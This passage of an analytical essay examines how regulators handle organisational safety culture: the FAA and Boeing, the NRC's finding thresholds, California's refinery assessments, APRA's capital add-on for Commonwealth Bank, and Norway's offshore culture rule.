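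### Boeing's reply and the position in late 2026

The panel had given Boeing six months to produce an action plan, and the FAA cut this to 90 days. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one. Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) describes each of its actions as "either complete or substantially underway", a description that doesn't distinguish finished actions from unfinished ones.

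Some of the changes directly address staff complaints. Boeing no longer assigns a Speak Up report to the direct manager of whoever filed it, and staff can track their reports online. Reports rose by 220% between 2023 and 2024. The new protections may well have encouraged people to report, but Boeing had also made the portal easier to use, and the accident had made everyone more alert to defects, so the increase doesn't show how far trust had recovered. It would help to know how many people reported their own mistakes.

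The best figures on retaliation come from an outside company's survey, overseen by the FAA, of the Boeing employees who check aircraft on the agency's behalf. In 2024, 8.9% said they had experienced what they saw as interference in the previous 12 months, down from 12.1% in 2023 and 13.9% in 2022. About 600 people replied, so 8.9% is more than 50 people. A third of those invited did not reply, and if interference was twice as common among them, the true figure for 2024 would be about 12%. The downward trend is still encouraging, unless the people who did not reply changed from year to year.

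Training has improved most clearly on the factory floor. Each new member of the 737 door team must now watch a task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. That is much closer to a test of competence than completing an online course is. Boeing's report also mentions that nearly 160,000 employees received safety and quality training in 2024, but that figure is another count of people trained.

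The FAA has been giving Boeing back some of its independence. From September 2025 the company and the agency took weekly turns at the final safety checks on new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the two were reaching similar findings, and that the FAA let Boeing take over the checks entirely in July 2026. The FAA also raised the limit on 737 MAX production from 38 a month to 47. Comparing the two sets of inspectors was a sensible way to test whether Boeing could judge a finished aircraft, and few assessments of culture have had anything like it. It did not test whether mechanics were willing to report their mistakes.

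Earlier in the year, Boeing paid the FAA a US$3.1 million fine over widespread safety violations (Reuters, *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations*, 2026). In November, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

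The FAA's final rule will make Boeing's voluntary safety management system compulsory in 2027, giving inspectors a legal basis for checking it. This is management-based regulation, so much will depend on whether inspectors look beyond the manuals. In 2024 the panel doubted that the FAA was ready, and urged it to train its inspectors and agree with the industry on clear measures of success.

Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, seems to accept the limits of paper evidence. In Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026), he warns that a company relying only on dashboards and reports can lose touch with the factory floor, where difficult information usually surfaces first. He adds that people will keep raising concerns if they feel heard, respected and protected. The day before he spoke, Boeing's commercial division announced it would cut 5% of its workforce,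 partly through layoffs, so employees who raise concerns this winter will do so while managers are deciding who loses their job.

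## What the law can require, and what follows a poor assessment

The FAA's new rule addresses Boeing's culture through the company's safety management system. Some other laws are more direct, and some are less. The most direct require a company to promote a good safety culture. Narrower ones require it to assess its own culture and correct any problems it finds. Some regulators publish their expectations and rely on inspectors to notice when a company falls short. Other laws protect people who report mistakes or halt unsafe work, without mentioning culture. A regulator with wide enough powers, such as a bank supervisor, can also raise a company's costs until it sees an improvement.

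### A duty to promote a good culture

Norway's offshore rules have required companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture since 2002. The EU's railway safety directive, as revised in 2016, similarly requires train operators and the companies that run the track to use their safety management systems to promote "a culture of mutual trust, confidence and learning". A 2018 EU regulation also requires each company to have a strategy for continually improving its safety culture, using expertise and recognised methods.

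A train operator needs a safety certificate from the EU Agency for Railways or a national safety authority to run trains. The national authority supervises the operator, which can lose the certificate if it stops meeting the conditions. In theory, a railway that failed to promote mutual trust might have to stop running trains. But the authority would have to show that the company had not promoted trust, and the company could cite its strategy, its posters and a list of workshops as evidence that it had.

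In *New Strategies for Safety Regulators* (2005), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins describes the same difficulty with the broad duty to keep a workplace as safe as is reasonably practicable. He points out that it may be easy to show after an accident that an employer failed in this duty, but before one, an inspector has to judge how well the employer manages risk. That is a matter of degree, so there is no simple answer to whether the employer complies. Police can enforce a speed limit against a driver who has harmed nobody, because the limit is a number. A duty to promote trust is even harder to reduce to a number than a duty to control risk.

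Hopkins also notes that if a regulator has formally accepted a company's safety system, breaking that system's rules can be an offence. The same approach might work for safety culture. If a railway's strategy promises private interviews with 50 drivers a year, an inspector can ask for the dates. But because the company writes the strategy, a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise very little.

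### A duty to assess one's own culture

California's rule for oil refineries is more specific, and its history begins with an explosion in Texas. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid spilled from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people who had been working at temporary offices nearby. The Canada Energy Regulator lists cost-cutting and a "check the box" mentality among the contributing factors.

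Consultants hired by the refinery's managers to assess its culture reported in January 2005 that they had never seen a site where so many workers felt they might die that day. No law required BP to commission the assessment or to act on the result.

After the explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it. The panel surveyed and interviewed staff at all five of BP's American refineries and reported in January 2007. It found that each refinery had its own process safety culture, and that at some of them BP had not created enough trust for people to raise problems freely. It recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board on progress for at least five years. This put pressure on BP but did not bind any other company.

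In August 2012 a corroded pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Nineteen workers escaped from a cloud of vapour that then caught fire, and about 15,000 people in the area sought medical treatment. California rewrote its refinery rules, and the version that took effect in October 2017 requires every refinery to assess its process safety culture at least every five years. The assessment team must include an employee representative, and it has to examine:

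- how well the refinery's system for reporting hazards works
- how managers respond to the reports
- whether the refinery makes sure that incentive schemes don't discourage reporting
- whether it puts process safety first during emergencies and other abnormal conditions.

The refinery manager signs the report and has two years to carry out corrective actions. Within three years of the report, the team must check whether each action worked. An assessment of the workshop under this rule would almost certainly have included the bonus formula.

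Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, can penalise a refinery that skips the assessment, leaves workers off the team or misses a deadline. The rule sets no penalty for a poor result, so the refinery has less reason to hide one. But the company still organises the assessment, and it might respond to a finding of mistrust with a training course. The check after three years is the best protection against this, because the team has to say whether the course changed anything.

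Canada's nuclear regulator introduced a similar duty in 2018. Nuclear power companies must commit to safety culture in their governing documents and assess it thoroughly at least every five years. Once this is a licence condition, the regulator can enforce it with orders and penalties. Its specialists can judge whether the company's method was sound, but the company collects the evidence. Five years is also a long time between assessments. The Snorre Alpha platform changed operator and had its blowout within about two years of its survey.

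### Expectations backed by inspection

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has chosen not to make safety culture a legal duty. In its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the NRC says it expects everyone it regulates to "establish and maintain a positive safety culture", which it defines as a shared commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals". Some commenters on the draft asked how the NRC would enforce this, and it answered that such policies cannot be "binding upon, or enforceable against" the companies.

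The NRC's approach dates from an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the cooling water. Staff had been replacing the filters on the plant's air monitors every other day because rust kept clogging them, but they had not traced the rust to the lid. The NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 but agreed to wait until February.

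Congress's auditors urged the NRC to find a way to assess safety culture. In 2004 the commissioners rejected both a regulation and a routine culture inspection, according to McKenna (2023) in *Results of the Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review*. They also told staff not to survey plant employees, and to rely on inspectors' observations and other, more objective evidence. They had some reason to be wary of subjective judgements. The NRC had replaced its previous rating system in 2000 because people saw it as inconsistent and highly subjective, according to King (2026) in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*.

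The NRC was stricter with Davis-Besse itself. When it let the plant restart in 2004, it ordered five years of yearly independent assessments that had to cover safety culture. So the NRC can make an assessment compulsory for one company without a general rule.

#### From a finding to a cause

Inspectors at every plant record failings as findings, which the NRC grades Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most dangerous. An inspector also looks for the main cause of each finding. Suppose a technician skips a step and leaves a valve closed. If the technician was in a hurry, the inspector might attribute the mistake to human performance. If the company had known for a year that the instructions were confusing, the cause might be poor problem identification and resolution. If a colleague had noticed the closed valve but was afraid to mention it, the cause would be the environment for raising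 concerns.

Twice a year the NRC counts the findings from the previous 12 months. Under the NRC's current manual, *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), 20 findings about human performance or 12 about problem-solving make a "theme". For employees' fear of raising concerns, the NRC looks back 18 months, and a single finding is enough if it affected more than one person. Serious enforcement action over discrimination against an employee is also enough. If a theme about human performance or problem-solving appears in three reviews in a row, the NRC opens a "cross-cutting issue". If the issue remains at the next review, the NRC may ask the company for an independent culture assessment.

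This process is slow because the four reviews cover two and a half years of findings, and a plant would need at least 40 findings about human performance to reach that point. The consequences are also mild. The NRC can call meetings, and as a last resort its senior officials can speak to the company's board.

The NRC can act sooner after a more dangerous finding. Its manual sorts plants into five columns according to their findings and performance figures such as emergency shutdowns.

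| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does about culture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than Green, apart from White findings the company identified itself | Counts findings by cause |
| 2 | Other White results | Also follows up if inspectors notice a culture problem |
| 3 | One Yellow result | May request an independent assessment if culture contributed and the company missed it |
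| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | Expects a third-party assessment, and either makes its own or validates the third party's |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does the same as in column 4, and orders the plant to shut down |

An "independent" assessor can work for the same company if they have no responsibility for the areas they assess, while a "third-party" assessor must come from outside. The NRC can keep a plant in column 4 until the company has met its commitments, even after closing the original findings. That gives the company a strong reason to act on the assessment, although the policy statement is not binding.

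#### Whether it works

McKenna's review gives some evidence that the causes inspectors record are meaningful. As Gavrilas (2025) summarises it in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of column 1, and nearly twice as likely to have an event that could have led towards an accident within a year. This link is useful as a warning, but it doesn't show that culture caused the decline. A plant with many small failings might go on to have a larger one for other reasons, such as old equipment.

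McKenna also describes two companies whose plants had cross-cutting issues and entered column 3 in 2008. Inspectors thought the companies had identified the right cultural causes and decided not to assess the culture themselves. By 2010 both plants were back in column 3, and by 2011 one was in column 4 and the other was under special oversight for shut-down plants. But none of the five plants that had a full NRC culture assessment in column 4 has since returned to column 3 or 4. Five plants is a small sample, and they also had intensive inspections and strong reasons to improve, so their results can't be attributed to the culture assessment alone.

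The NRC has struggled to get companies to act earlier. Until 2015, it could open a cross-cutting issue after four findings with the same specific cause if it also doubted that the company would deal with them. A 2014 review found that some companies had several issues open over several reviews and didn't appear to do anything meaningful about them. The NRC raised its thresholds, partly to give companies time to respond. The number of Green findings then fell by almost 75% between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC had changed how it screened them. At the time of McKenna's review, no plant had reached the threshold for a cross-cutting issue in human performance or problem-solving since 2015.

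#### What changed in 2025 and 2026

A 2024 law and a May 2025 executive order required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome. Some of those the NRC consulted wanted to scrap the programme that counts cultural causes. Gavrilas, then the NRC's top official, advised keeping it because it was the only part of reactor oversight that tracked safety culture. In January 2026 the commissioners agreed to simplify the programme (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

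Inspectors used to choose from 23 specific causes, such as particular kinds of human error, and now choose from the three broad areas. Gavrilas reports that the choice had been subjective, and that inspectors and companies spent more effort on it as a plant approached a threshold. The broader areas should leave less to argue about, but companies will learn less from them about what to fix. The change also removes one criterion for a theme, which was six findings with the same specific cause. Plants had met that criterion six times since 2015.

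Three White results in one area of performance used to put a plant in column 3, where inspectors must check independently whether culture contributed. Now a plant needs a Yellow result to get there, however many White ones it has. McKenna had already criticised the NRC for raising the number of White results required from two to three in 2015 without considering the effect on culture. One plant had three White results in four years and then a Yellow one in 2020, and McKenna thought an earlier culture assessment might have helped. But no plant had reached column 3 through White findings alone since 2015, so the latest change may make little difference in most years.

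The NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) partly fills this gap. Since May 2026, inspectors who find a culture problem at a column 2 plant have had guidance on using a follow-up procedure originally written for cases where staff are afraid to speak up.

The largest change is to inspection. In March, the NRC (2026) announced that it had approved a leaner programme. King had estimated that the changes would cut direct inspection hours by 38%. They also raise the threshold for writing up a minor failing. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this will mean fewer documented findings of very low significance. The culture programme counts these findings. Suppose a plant would have had 24 human-performance findings in a year, but inspectors now write up a third fewer. The total falls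 to 16, below the threshold of 20, so the theme disappears although nothing at the plant has changed. The commissioners asked staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme, but the May manual still uses 20 and 12.

King defends the cuts by pointing out that potential accident precursors have fallen by about 60% in 25 years, and that emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the early 2000s. These are good reasons to inspect the industry less, but they are little evidence of how quickly inspectors would notice one plant getting worse. Matthew Marzano, one of the commissioners, voted for the simpler labels but thought it premature to stop adding up White findings. He warned in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045* that extensive changes were acceptable only if the NRC kept an adequate way to detect decline.

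The stronger measures are not currently in use. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* lists 90 of the 95 reactors in column 1 for 2025 and the other five in column 2. None was in a column where the NRC would normally expect a third-party assessment of culture.

### Protecting people who report or stop work

A law can also regulate the conditions that shape a culture instead of the culture itself. The EU's Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report certain safety incidents. Their employer may not penalise them for what they report, and the state generally may not prosecute unintentional breaches that it learned of only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Every organisation must consult staff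 representatives and then write down how it applies these principles, and each country must name a body to which employees can complain.

This turns Reason's idea of a just culture into rights that an individual can claim. A court can decide whether an airline suspended a pilot because of a report far more easily than whether its pilots trust it. But the pilot has to be willing to complain and to connect the report with how the airline treated them afterwards. An employer can give someone worse shifts for several months without putting the reason in writing. The regulation also leaves criminal law largely to each country, so a pilot may still worry about being prosecuted after a serious accident.

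California's refinery rule protects the authority to stop work. Employees can refuse a task that could reasonably lead to death or serious injury, and the operator in charge of a unit can shut it down because of a process safety hazard. People may still not use this authority. Chevron already had a stop-work policy at Richmond, but its own surveys showed staff had become less willing to use it between 2008 and 2010. Investigators of the fire suggested that people may hold back because they expect someone more senior to decide, don't want to delay the work, or fear reprisals.

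A ban on retaliation deals only with the fear of reprisals, and how well it protects workers depends on its wording. The manager of the technician who lost her bonus could truthfully say that he had applied the usual formula and punished nobody. To protect her, the law would have to ban any loss of pay that results from a justified stoppage, whatever the employer's motive, and an inspector could check the payroll for such losses.

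The law can also make a named executive responsible. European aviation companies must have an accountable manager with the authority to pay for whatever safety requires. This settles who is responsible, although in practice the manager may do no more than sign another document. Australia went further with its banks. Since 2018, the largest have had to register their accountable executives and defer part of those executives' pay, which the executives can lose if they fail in their duties.

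### A billion dollars of capital

Australia's bank regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), could act against Commonwealth Bank without proving that it had breached any duty about culture. In August 2017 the country's financial intelligence agency sued the bank for failing to report more than 50,000 large cash deposits on time. APRA then appointed a three-person panel to examine the bank's governance, culture and accountability. The panel reported in 2018 that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the institution. It described the bank as complacent and slow to deal with non-financial risks, with senior managers who were too reluctant to challenge one another.

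APRA added A$1 billion to the capital the bank had to hold, and the bank gave a legally enforceable promise to carry out the panel's recommendations. Capital is funding from a bank's owners that absorbs losses. Unlike with a fine, the bank kept the money, but it had to fund more of its business with shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing. If the difference were six percentage points, the extra requirement would cost A$60 million a year. An independent reviewer reported regularly on the bank's progress. APRA halved the extra requirement in 2020 and removed the rest in 2022.

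The A$1 billion capital requirement gave the bank a reason to keep working after the publicity faded, because every year of delay cost money. It also let APRA relax the requirement in stages. But a company can't know in advance how much complacency would lead to a requirement of that size, and another supervisor might have chosen half as much or nothing. The case also began with a failure to report deposits, which no one had to infer from the bank's attitudes. A similar requirement would be harder to justify for a bank whose only known fault was a culture that an assessor disliked. Many safety regulators also have no equivalent of a capital requirement that they can raise and lower.

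### How the approaches compare

The table compares how clearly each approach defines what a company must do, how hard it is to satisfy by box-ticking, and how easily a regulator can enforce it.

| Approach | Clarity | Resistance to box-ticking | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to promote a good culture | Low | Low, since a programme can pass as a culture | Strong powers that are hard to use on culture alone |
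| Duty to assess and correct | High on timing and topics, lower on quality | Moderate if someone checks whether the corrections worked | Good for missed steps, weak for a poor culture |
| Expectations backed by inspection | Low in the policy, high in the thresholds | Fairly high, since it starts from real failings | Indirect, and strongest after a serious finding |
| Protection for reporting and stopping work | High | Fairly high if inspectors check individual cases | Good where someone complains or records show a loss |
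| Supervisory discretion | Low | High if the supervisor investigates thoroughly | Strong, but open to inconsistency |

Clear rules are often easier to satisfy by box-ticking. A requirement to carry out an assessment every five years is clear, but a company can meet it with a poor assessment. APRA's approach is hard to satisfy with paperwork because nobody outside APRA knows exactly what would satisfy it.

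Protecting individuals comes closest to having both, because a payslip or a disciplinary letter concerns one person and one event. But it covers too little, since a company could be fair to everyone who reports a problem and still ignore every report.

A regulator can also combine the approaches. California's rule requires an assessment and protects stop-work authority, so assessors can check whether people use that authority. The NRC applies its thresholds alongside a federal ban on retaliating against nuclear workers, and one serious case of retaliation can create a theme that would otherwise take a dozen or more findings.

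### Penalties and candour

A heavier penalty gives a company more reason to improve its culture, but also more reason to hide the evidence. Suppose 60 of a refinery's 200 technicians know of someone who lost pay for halting a job. If a poor result has little consequence, perhaps 80% of them, or 48, would mention it in an interview. If a poor result could close their unit, perhaps only 30%, or 18, would. A much better refinery, where 23 technicians knew of a case and 80% of them mentioned it, would also produce about 18 reports, so the assessor would struggle to tell the two apart.

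Managers face the same choice when they write a self-assessment. After the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, APRA asked 36 other banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against its findings. In July 2019, it added A$500 million each to the capital requirements of ANZ, National Australia Bank and Westpac because of weaknesses the banks had identified in their self-assessments. APRA could hardly have ignored those weaknesses, and a public inquiry had already exposed serious misconduct at the big banks. But anyone drafting the next self-assessment would remember that reporting weaknesses had led to higher capital requirements.

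Some nuclear companies left cross-cutting issues open for several reviews when little depended on them, so removing the consequences doesn't solve the problem. A regulator can instead base the penalty on what the company does after the assessment. Under California's approach, a refinery can admit that its incentive scheme discourages reporting without being fined, and is penalised only if it then does nothing. It still has a reason to leave out problems that would be expensive to correct, but a weaker one than if the admission brought a fine.

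The NRC no longer counts a White finding towards a company's column if the company identified the problem itself, though inspectors still check that the company has fixed it. Gavrilas estimated that about 20% of White findings over the previous ten years might have qualified for this exemption. The exemption rewards companies for looking for problems, but it could hide a decline if a plant keeps finding serious faults in its own work. The NRC also expects arguments over who found a problem first.

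Separating the assessor from the enforcer goes further. In the American scheme for pilots, NASA receives the reports and has no power to punish anyone. In American nuclear power, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own body, evaluates plants and keeps its reports confidential. NRC inspectors can read them under an agreement with the institute, and Gavrilas suggested that the NRC rely on them more if it dropped its own culture programme. Plant staff may well be more open with other nuclear operators than with the NRC. But the public can't read the reports, and the industry pays for the institute.

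Separation also needs an exception for immediate danger. If a technician tells a confidential assessor that a relief valve has been jammed shut, the assessor can't wait until the next annual summary to report it. Staff should know about the exception before the interview, even if it makes some of them more guarded, because they would trust the assessor less if they learned about it afterwards.

For the workshop, a regulator could have someone other than the inspector interview the technicians, and promise not to base a fine on their answers. The assessor would tell the managers and the inspector that people lose pay for halting jobs, without saying who had mentioned it, and the managers would have six months to change the formula. The inspector would then compare the stoppage log with the payroll. If the law banned such deductions and the payroll still showed them, she could fine the company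 without relying on what technicians had said in confidence. The managers might respond by keeping some stoppages out of the log, so she would also need to compare it with the production records.

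## Should regulators leave culture alone? The arguments and the evidence from Norway

The inspector can compare the workshop's payroll with its stoppage log without mentioning culture. She needs a rule against docking pay for a justified stoppage, and records good enough to check compliance. If that protects the technicians, a regulator might reasonably leave culture to the company. Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt, psychologists who study safety in organisations, argued for this in a 2013 chapter, *Why regulators should stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead*.

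They object to regulators prescribing, monitoring or enforcing norms and assumptions. They think regulators should focus on the parts of a safety management system that outsiders can see and companies can change. They also think a culture requirement could make a company less safe. *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) quotes their warning that trying to understand and use the concept draws attention away from "more manifest safety issues". For example, the workshop's managers may spend time debating what "mutual trust" means and not replace a worn pressure gauge.

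### The case for keeping to rules

One argument for leaving culture alone is that experts can't agree on what safety culture is, so a company can't know what the law requires of it. But regulators already enforce vague terms. *Regulating the intangible. Searching for safety culture in the Norwegian petroleum industry* points out that Norway's offshore regulations require all activities to be "prudent" without saying what that means, and that international shipping rules demand "good seamanship". Captains can follow that rule because courts have been deciding what counts as bad seamanship for well over a century. "Safety culture" might acquire a legal meaning in the same way, but only if a regulator enforced it and companies appealed.

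Grote and Weichbrodt's case also relies on the claim that outsiders can't judge a culture reliably, and the evidence so far mostly supports them. The Rotterdam assessments, for example, never showed whether two separate teams would give a company the same grade. A regulator needs that consistency much more when fining a company than when asking a manager an awkward question.

Another premise is that culture does not change on command. An inspector cannot order the workshop's managers to stop believing that output comes first, but she can order them to stop deducting pay for stoppages, and after a few years the belief may fade. Grote and Weichbrodt could reply that they recommend exactly this, because the order is a rule about pay. So the disagreement is narrower than the title of their chapter suggests. Both sides want rules about pay, reporting and reprisals, but they disagree about whether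 also putting the word "culture" in the law helps.

They also argue that policing norms goes beyond a regulator's role. Most people would be uneasy about a government agency that inspected employees' beliefs. In practice, a regulator that tells a company what culture to have also takes on some of the responsibility for the result. The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to avoid both problems. According to *Regulating the intangible*, it advises regulators to set a general requirement for management systems and use it to make their expectations about culture clear, rather than write detailed requirements for culture or regulate it as a whole. They should then rely on a shared understanding of the term, dialogue and steady contact with the company. This is close to Grote and Weichbrodt's view of what the law should contain, but it involves regulators talking about culture a great deal.

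Susan Silbey, a sociologist at MIT, made a different objection in a 2009 essay, *Taming Prometheus*. She argued that talk of safety culture tends to focus on the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority, and to leave out conflicts of interest and differences in power. In the workshop, a culture programme might teach technicians to speak up, while the managers who set the bonus formula attend only to give the opening speech. The concept of safety culture doesn't require this narrow focus. INSAG's 1991 report covered policies, resources and rewards as well as attitudes, and California's refinery assessments must examine incentive schemes. But companies may still prefer to work on their technicians' attitudes, since that costs less than changing how they pay people.

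### Norway's rule and what companies made of it

Norway tested these arguments when it adopted its offshore culture rule in August 2001. The original version required companies to promote a sound health, safety and environment culture to help ensure that "everyone" in the industry took responsibility for these matters. The regulator, later called the Petroleum Safety Authority, had wanted companies to look at management, working conditions and how parts of an organisation affect one another.

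The regulator deliberately left the term undefined so that each company would work out its own approach. It later published a pamphlet, but Bye and colleagues found that the pamphlet's definitions were inconsistent. One page defined culture as a group's knowledge, values, norms, ideas and attitudes. The same chapter added technology, economics, law and anything else that influences daily life, so the definition excluded very little. The officials they interviewed were unsure why the rule covered health and the environment as well as safety. Some thought it was simply because the regulator was responsible for all three.

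*Regulating the intangible* gives the fullest account of what happened next. The researchers interviewed eight people from the regulator and 13 from the industry, but no front-line workers, and looked at culture programmes in three oil companies.

One official had expected the rule to be "food for the consultants", and said the prediction had proved right. Consultants sold surveys as a complete answer to the requirement. In other programmes, workers were asked to sign individual contracts or given T-shirts that read "I am responsible for safety here". Many companies chose behaviour-based safety, in which people watch how colleagues work and correct unsafe habits. That can be useful on a drill floor, but it does little about an onshore manager who moves a deadline forward. Silbey's essay, published several years after these programmes began, describes them well.

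The companies' interpretation had a basis in the rule, which referred to "everyone" taking responsibility. In 2011 the regulator reworded the rule, which now requires companies to encourage a sound culture "through continuous work to reduce risk" and to improve health, safety and the environment. The new wording omits "everyone" and treats a sound culture as a result of work to reduce risk, whereas the original treated it as a way to make people take responsibility.

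The new guidance that came with it says that culture "is not an individual quality" and that managers' behaviour is a key part of it at every level. It also suggests that a company with a sound culture will critically examine conflicts between its goals. On paper, this deals with most of Silbey's objection. The new wording also moves the rule towards Grote and Weichbrodt's position, because an inspector can check whether a company keeps working to reduce risk without judging what anyone believes. But the regulator took almost ten years to make the change, and by then many companies had bought their programmes.

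Other researchers who studied the rule were more critical. According to Bye and colleagues, Karlsen and Valen (2011) suspected that it was mostly political rhetoric and "window dressing". Jacob Kringen followed the regulator's work in 2005 and 2006 for his doctorate and found that the effort gradually lost momentum, partly because nobody had systematically worked out how culture should fit with the existing regulations. Jean-Christophe Le Coze and Siri Wiig interviewed six of the regulator's staff for a study published in 2013, partly to judge what a similar rule might do in France. They found that some staff had trouble applying the concept in audits and accident investigations.

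These studies largely agree that companies and inspectors were confused and that the early programmes missed the point. The researchers disagree about whether the confusion did any good. Kringen thought the concept might distract people from more tangible problems, much as Grote and Weichbrodt feared, but he also thought it had given them a chance to reflect. Le Coze and Wiig accepted that it might push companies to explore matters they would otherwise have ignored. *Regulating the intangible* goes furthest, arguing that the vagueness was productive because it led companies to look for risks in unfamiliar places. That may be true of a large oil company with its own safety researchers, but a small contractor with no one to look for such risks would probably just buy the survey.

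### The accident report that found a violation

The regulator once concluded that a company had violated the new requirement, after two containers crushed a worker to death during a lifting operation on an offshore installation in November 2002. According to Bye and colleagues' analysis of the investigation report, the investigators found that groups of workers had often ignored procedures together, that incident reporting was inadequate, and that managers knew about the problem and had done nothing. They inferred from this that the safety culture was poor and therefore in violation.

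Bye and colleagues object to the investigators' logic. The investigators assumed that a poor culture leads people to break procedures, so when they observed violations, they concluded that the culture was poor. But people also break procedures because they haven't been trained in them or because the procedures are badly written, and the report itself listed both causes. The reasoning was also circular, because the investigators inferred the poor culture from the violations and then listed it as one of their causes.

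An argument like this can carry some weight as evidence. Suppose 20 of 100 installations have a poor safety culture, and staff at 90% of those often ignore procedures. Suppose staff at 40% of the other 80 do so too, mainly because of poor training and bad instructions. Staff then often ignore procedures at 50 installations, 18 of which have a poor culture. An investigator who finds this behaviour at an installation should raise the estimated chance of a poor culture there from 20% to 36%. That is enough to justify further questions, but an investigator who cited installations for poor culture on this evidence alone would be wrong nearly two times out of three.

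Six people from the regulator told Bye and colleagues what happened when accident reports criticised a company's culture. Newspapers seized on the criticism, and one company's share price fell. Oil companies and trade unions accused the regulator of exaggerating, and the unions took the criticism as an insult to their members. The argument over the word "culture" drew attention away from the reports' findings. The regulator then decided to use both the concept and the rule very sparingly.

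It has apparently kept to that. Investigators considered using the rule in three cases in 2012 and 2013, a gas leak and two near-accidents involving the stability of an installation, and decided against it each time. The gas leak report instead listed concrete weaknesses, such as an inadequate design, poor work instructions, and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. By then the regulator had developed a framework for managing safety barriers, meaning the equipment, people and procedures that stop a fault from becoming an accident. Its staff thought companies found this easier to understand than culture. This strongly supports Grote and Weichbrodt's argument, since the regulator tried to enforce a culture rule and then went back to describing specific faults.

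Bye and colleagues recommend looking beyond "poor HSE culture" to explain accidents, and suggest that investigators might do best to drop the term. They also want separate bodies to investigate for punishment and for learning, as in Norwegian transport, where the police do the first and an independent board does the second. But changing the vocabulary may not be enough. *Trapped by compliance?* (2017) examined the petroleum regulator's investigation reports and found that the logic of compliance can return even when the regulator is trying to get beyond it. If inspectors mainly produce lists of broken rules, companies will tend to respond by telling workers to follow the rules.

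### Questions for top managers

The rule's defenders say it has mattered most in conversations between the regulator and companies. The officials Bye and colleagues interviewed said that everything the regulator takes up with companies must have a basis in the regulations. Some of them called the culture rule a "communication paragraph" because it let them raise subjects that technical rules did not cover.

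One of these subjects was what senior executives know about safety. Officials began asking top managers what information they had about how safe their operations really were. An official interviewed for *Regulating the intangible* said the managers couldn't answer and fell back on monthly accident statistics. Those statistics would have looked reassuring at a company like BP before the Texas City explosion. The study also quotes a complaint from the regulator's side that safety staff bring top managers risk analyses of a valve, when the decisions that matter most for safety often seem unrelated to safety.

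The rule also seems to have changed how the regulator's own engineers think. One said they had taken a long time to see the point of it but could now defend it "from here to eternity". The same engineer hoped the regulator would never use it as the legal basis for a decision. Another official spoke approvingly of an investigation team that had considered issuing an order under the rule but didn't. Both seemed to value the rule as a reason to discuss culture, and to fear that enforcing it would end those discussions.

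It is harder to say how much of this depended on the word "culture". A regulator with authority over a company's management system could also ask what information reaches the chief executive, though perhaps nobody would have thought to. The rule made engineers consider matters outside their training, which a narrower rule might not have done. But some company representatives said they would have run their culture programmes anyway, and that the rule only added weight to discussions they were already having.

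There is also no direct evidence that the rule made anyone safer. The study relies on the memories of officials and managers who had dealt with the rule for years, some of whom had helped to introduce it. They may have been keen to find value in it. Since the researchers did not interview front-line workers, the study can't show whether a drill operator became more willing to stop a job. It doesn't compare accident rates either, and such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the rule applied to every company from the same date.

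Other countries would also find Norway's approach hard to copy. Norwegian regulators, companies and unions have long worked together on safety. Bye and colleagues add that the regulator has considerable informal power because it influences who gets future exploration licences. An oil company that hopes to drill for another 30 years therefore has good reason to take the regulator's informal questions seriously. A regulator without that influence would have less power over a company that ignored a rule everyone knew the regulator would never enforce.

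The published studies mostly cover the rule's first 15 years, so they don't show whether the regulator, which became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority in 2024, has become more willing to enforce it.

### How the regulator enforced its ordinary rules

Norway's Office of the Auditor General (2019) examined how well the same regulator enforced its more conventional requirements between 2013 and 2017, and studied four installations and onshore plants in detail. It concluded that in these cases the regulator's supervision had only a limited effect on how companies handled health, safety and the environment. In several of them, companies told the regulator they had corrected a fault when they hadn't, and the regulator did not check.

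Inspectors on the Goliat platform repeatedly found inadequate control of ignition sources, which are anything that could set fire to leaking gas. The regulator made controlling them a condition for start-up and gave its consent in January 2016. The company, Eni, said it had corrected the serious faults. In autumn 2017 the regulator found the same problem and ordered the platform to stop production. That was the only time in the five years that it suspended a company's operations. It had never used its powers to fine companies.

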